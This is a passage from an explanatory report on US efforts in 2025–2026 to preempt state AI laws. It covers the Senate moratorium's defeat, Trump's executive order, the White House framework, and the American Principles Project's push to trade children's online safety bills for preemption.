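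Transformer gave more of the credit to Bullock and Arnold's analysis and to the groups that circulated it, including Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which both campaign for AI safety rules. In its account, Blackburn accepted the deal because she believed it protected children and artists, and withdrew when she learned that it might not. This matches her remarks at the time. In a statement on Monday, she called the language unacceptable "to those who need these protections the most", and on the Senate floor she spoke of "problems with the language".

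In *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win* (Blackburn, 2025), an article dated July 7, Blackburn pointed instead to the 37 attorneys general and 17 Republican governors who had spoken out against the moratorium. She did not mention Bannon or Davis. The state officials had made it easier for Republicans to oppose the measure, but their letters cannot explain why she changed her mind on Monday, because they had written before Sunday night and she made the deal anyway. They could have changed her mind only by objecting to the new text as well. That is possible, since she told the Senate that she had been unable to find a compromise that would protect them.

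The child-safety groups fit the timing better because they responded to the new text within hours. Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology, complained that the text had been written without consulting the group and urged senators to reject it. Blackburn had presented the deal as a way to protect children, so their opposition was especially awkward for her.

The flaw in the text probably best explains why Blackburn wanted to leave the deal. Bannon and Davis made staying politically risky for her and promised to support her if she left, which may be why she moved so quickly. But everything happened on the same Monday, and nobody outside her office can say with much confidence which pressure came first or mattered most.

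Neither APP nor Schweppe appears in the accounts by Nguyen, Transformer, or Brown and O'Brien, or in Andrews's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*. To show that conservative organizations had also opposed the moratorium, Cantwell's office named only the Heritage Foundation in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

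## Schweppe's return to APP and the later attempts at preemption

Republicans tried again less than five months after the Senate vote. In November 2025, Trump declared that the United States "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, wanted to put preemption into the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as a bill it has to pass.

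Unlike the budget bill, the defense bill would need Democratic votes in the Senate. Accounts differ on how closely the failed preemption proposal followed the original moratorium. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025) described a plan to preempt some state laws, with New York and California as the main concern. Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* described it as a repeat of the moratorium.

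### The executive order and the FTC

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order instead. Unlike the moratorium, it could not itself stop states from enforcing their AI laws, because an executive order only directs federal agencies. The order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and required the Commerce Department to review existing ones, according to the legal briefing *New Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025). It also returned to the broadband program, BEAD, by calling for a policy notice on its funding within 90 days.

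The FTC also had 90 days to issue a policy statement on "truthful outputs", as a timeline in the National Law Review shows. The statement was supposed to explain when the FTC Act's ban on deceiving consumers would override a state law. The theory behind the order was that a state law might make a developer alter a model's accurate answers, for example to avoid unequal results between racial groups, and that the developer would then be deceiving its customers. Skadden's *White House Launches National Framework Seeking To Preempt State AI Regulation* (2025) questioned whether Congress had given agencies enough authority to preempt state law in this way.

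It isn't clear whether Schweppe still worked at the FTC when Trump signed the order. Weingarten (2026), in *People — 'Project 2025' contributor steps away from FTC*, reported on February 10 that he had left to return to APP and called him a senior adviser at the agency "for much of 2025". Schweppe later wrote that he had served there "last year" before rejoining APP in February. Neither account gives his last day. He had left before the FTC's statement was due, around March 11, and no known record connects him with it. There is no known APP statement on the defense bill or the order.

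### The White House framework and Schweppe's terms

Trump had also asked Sacks and Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, to recommend a federal law. The White House published their framework on March 20, 2026, and asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". Unlike the moratorium, the framework also proposed federal rules. AI services that minors were likely to use would have to check users' ages and include features to reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm.

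Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* called the four-page document "thin on details". The Foundation for American Innovation's *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* (2026) was more favorable and said that the moratorium debate had produced a consensus against preemption "without a corresponding national framework".

Some of the moratorium's opponents had reached that position. Two days before the White House published its framework, Blackburn released a draft bill of her own, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which was meant to create a single national rulebook. Her *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence* lists Mike Davis, who had helped defeat the Cruz-Blackburn compromise, among the bill's supporters.

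Schweppe, by then a senior adviser at APP, welcomed the White House framework in a post on X the day it came out. He explained why in his newsletter, Populist Solutions, and APP republished the article. It is the only article by him on preemption that has surfaced. In it, he called the argument for the 2025 moratorium "fairly sound". As he described it, the argument was that the country had an interest in winning the AI race with China, that conservatives did not want California's left to control the technology, and that 50 sets of rules would overwhelm new companies with compliance costs.

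Schweppe objected that the public wanted some regulation, especially to protect children. He cited an OnMessage poll in which 81% of likely voters supported government guardrails on AI and 10% thought companies should innovate without restrictions. Ron Johnson and the Republican governors had made a federalist case, but Schweppe did not argue that states had a right to write these rules or would write better ones. He credited Blackburn with a key role in defeating the moratorium and claimed no part in it for himself or APP.

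Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation gave the strongest conservative reply, telling The Daily Signal that states were still "the American people's first and best line of defense against Big Tech". The poll does not support Schweppe on this point, because people who want guardrails may be happy to get them from their state. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, went further in June, calling the administration's attempts at preemption "bad policy" and "even worse politics", according to the Institute for Family Studies' *A GOP revolt over AI is taking shape* (2026).

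Schweppe set out what APP wanted in return for its support:

- the SCREEN Act, which would make pornography websites verify their users' ages
- the App Store Accountability Act, which would make app stores and developers do the same
- some protection for children who use AI chatbots, and some power over it for their parents

"We just have to make deals," he wrote. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Inside the Massive Advocacy Blitz to Set AI Regulations* that supporters of the AI industry were saying much the same in April. Nathan Leamer, who runs the advocacy group Build American AI, told her that protections for children were the only way to persuade the child-safety groups to accept preemption.

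Schweppe was optimistic about how much the framework already offered. He declared that "age verification is in", partly because Sacks and Leamer had reposted his tweet saying so. But the framework called only for "commercially reasonable" age checks, such as parental attestation, in which a parent vouches for a child's age. The age-check passage covered AI services, not pornography sites or app stores. The framework also warned Congress against "open-ended liability", although Schweppe's 2020 blueprint had relied on the threat of lawsuits to change how platforms behaved. Mitchell reported that many child-safety advocates disliked the framework because it put the duty of care on parents rather than the companies.

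States would have kept their generally applicable laws protecting children, such as bans on child sexual abuse material. A law on companion chatbots would not have qualified for this exception, or for the similar one in the moratorium. Its survival would have depended on whether Congress considered it an undue burden.

He also cited a Cygnal poll in which 81% of voters supported the SCREEN Act and 83% the App Store Accountability Act. APP had commissioned the poll, according to The Daily Signal's *Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids from Online Threats*, but his post didn't say so. Both measures may well be popular, but the figures don't show that voters would give up state AI laws to get them.

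### More money for the FTC

A national standard would depend heavily on federal enforcement, which Schweppe wants to increase. In *Fund the FTC*, an April 2026 newsletter post, he praised FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson and urged Congress to give the agency $575 million for the 2027 fiscal year. Trump had requested $427 million, and a House subcommittee had chosen $384 million. The post reproduced APP's March letter to congressional appropriators, which Schweppe had not signed. Terry Schilling and Paul Dupont, by then APP's policy director, signed it for the group.

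The letter argued that the FTC more than pays for itself, citing a $2.5 billion settlement with Amazon. It also praised the agency for enforcing the federal children's online privacy law and encouraging age verification. Neither the post nor the letter discussed AI or preemption, but someone who trusts the FTC this much has less reason to worry about moving power from the states to the federal government.

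Schweppe also wrote in the same post that recent budget cuts had reduced what the FTC could do, and the subcommittee's figure was a third below the one APP wanted. If Congress preempted state laws and kept the FTC's funding at that level, children could have good federal rules but fewer officials to enforce them. A deal could avoid this by letting state attorneys general enforce the federal rules, but Schweppe did not include that among his conditions.

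### Children's safety in exchange for preemption

On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte, who had defended the moratorium in the House, released a draft of the Great American AI Act with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The bill would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. It would also have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks.

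The moratorium had been much longer and broader. It covered the use of AI as well as its development, and it imposed no requirements on developers. Under the new wording, a state could probably have kept a law on companion chatbots if the law regulated the finished product rather than how a company built the model. APP is not known to have responded.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on June 8 that the White House was negotiating a different deal with Blackburn, which would preempt some state AI laws in exchange for bills on children's online safety and deepfakes. That day, officials including Kratsios met with four advocacy groups, and Schweppe attended for APP. He described the meeting to Politico for *White House's new push to block state AI laws* (2026).

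He said the officials understood that "a robust kid safety package is how you get to preemption" and wanted something that could win 60 votes in the Senate. They presented Blackburn's Kids Online Safety Act and the App Store Accountability Act as the core of the package. The advocates asked them to add Josh Hawley's GUARD Act, which deals with AI chatbots and children, or something like it, and Schweppe thought the officials were receptive. A White House official told Politico that nobody had agreed to anything and that the administration had no position on the proposals.

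Schweppe also said the advocates believed the plan would override most state rules on children and technology. They would support it only if strong federal rules on the same subjects replaced the state ones. He was describing the group's view, but it fits what he had written in March. He does not reject preemption outright, and would apparently accept it even for state child-safety laws if the federal replacement were strong enough.

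Another conservative advocate, whom Politico did not name, said preemption was normal but warned that such a trade might "block some future action that we need on the state level". Nobody in 2026 knows how chatbots will affect children in 2030, and a state that has given up its power to act would have to wait for Congress.

How serious that danger is depends on the kind of preemption Congress chooses, and Blackburn's position seems to have shifted. Her March draft set minimum child-safety rules and let states give minors greater protection. In June her spokesperson said the package was "not blanket preemption" but would stop states from legislating on "the same subject matter". If Congress had passed the GUARD Act as part of that package, states could later have adopted stricter chatbot rules under the March approach, but probably not under the June one. The advocates' request for federal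 chatbot rules could therefore have led to states losing the power to set stricter ones.

Free-market critics disliked the bargain for other reasons. Loesel (2026), in *A Pyrrhic Bargain on AI Preemption*, objected that it would "trade free expression online for free markets". Age checks affect adults too, because a website has to check everyone to identify the children. In his March post, Schweppe had dismissed opponents of age verification as "weirdos with anime avatars online", which does not answer that objection.

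APP's official statement that week, *Child Safety, Age Verification Take Center Stage in House* (June 10, 2026), did not address preemption. In it, Schilling urged House leaders to include the SCREEN Act and the App Store Accountability Act in any package. He did not say what APP would give up in return, so Schweppe's comments are the main evidence of the group's position.

Schweppe thought White House involvement had greatly improved the odds of preemption, but he did not know whether Democrats would vote for a package that included it, or Republicans for one that left it out. Trahan told Politico that, from what she had heard, Blackburn's effort sounded partisan and had no chance of passing. Even the Kids Online Safety Act differed between the two chambers. Zweifel-Keegan noted in *The plan to trade kids' safety rules for AI preemption* that the Senate version gave companies a duty of care,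 while the House version relied on parental controls.

House negotiators then dropped one of Schweppe's conditions, the App Store Accountability Act, from a bipartisan children's safety package. Reed (2026), who heads a technology trade association that opposed the act, welcomed its removal on June 22. House Republicans also appeared to have made concessions on overriding state laws, according to *US House child safety plan shows movement on preemption, 'knowledge'* (Whitford, 2026). APP would have gained less from this package than from the one Schweppe had discussed at the White House, but states might also have lost less. Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) reported on June 24 that lawmakers, advocates and administration officials were all resisting parts of the wider deal, and that Congress was running out of time that year.

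### The bills of December 2026

Congress had still not passed a preemption law by early December 2026. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a panel where a Utah legislator, a technology industry representative and a privacy advocate disagreed about whether Congress should pass one. The privacy advocate, Alan Butler, leads EPIC, which had criticized the Cruz-Blackburn compromise. EPIC had opposed every federal attempt at preemption since the executive order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

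By then, the main bills on advanced AI were very different from the moratorium. A December issue of the newsletter Transformer described three of them: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act from Democratic Senator Adam Schiff of California, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, which had one Republican backer. Each would create a federal regulator with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Neither APP nor Schweppe is known to have commented on the three bills.
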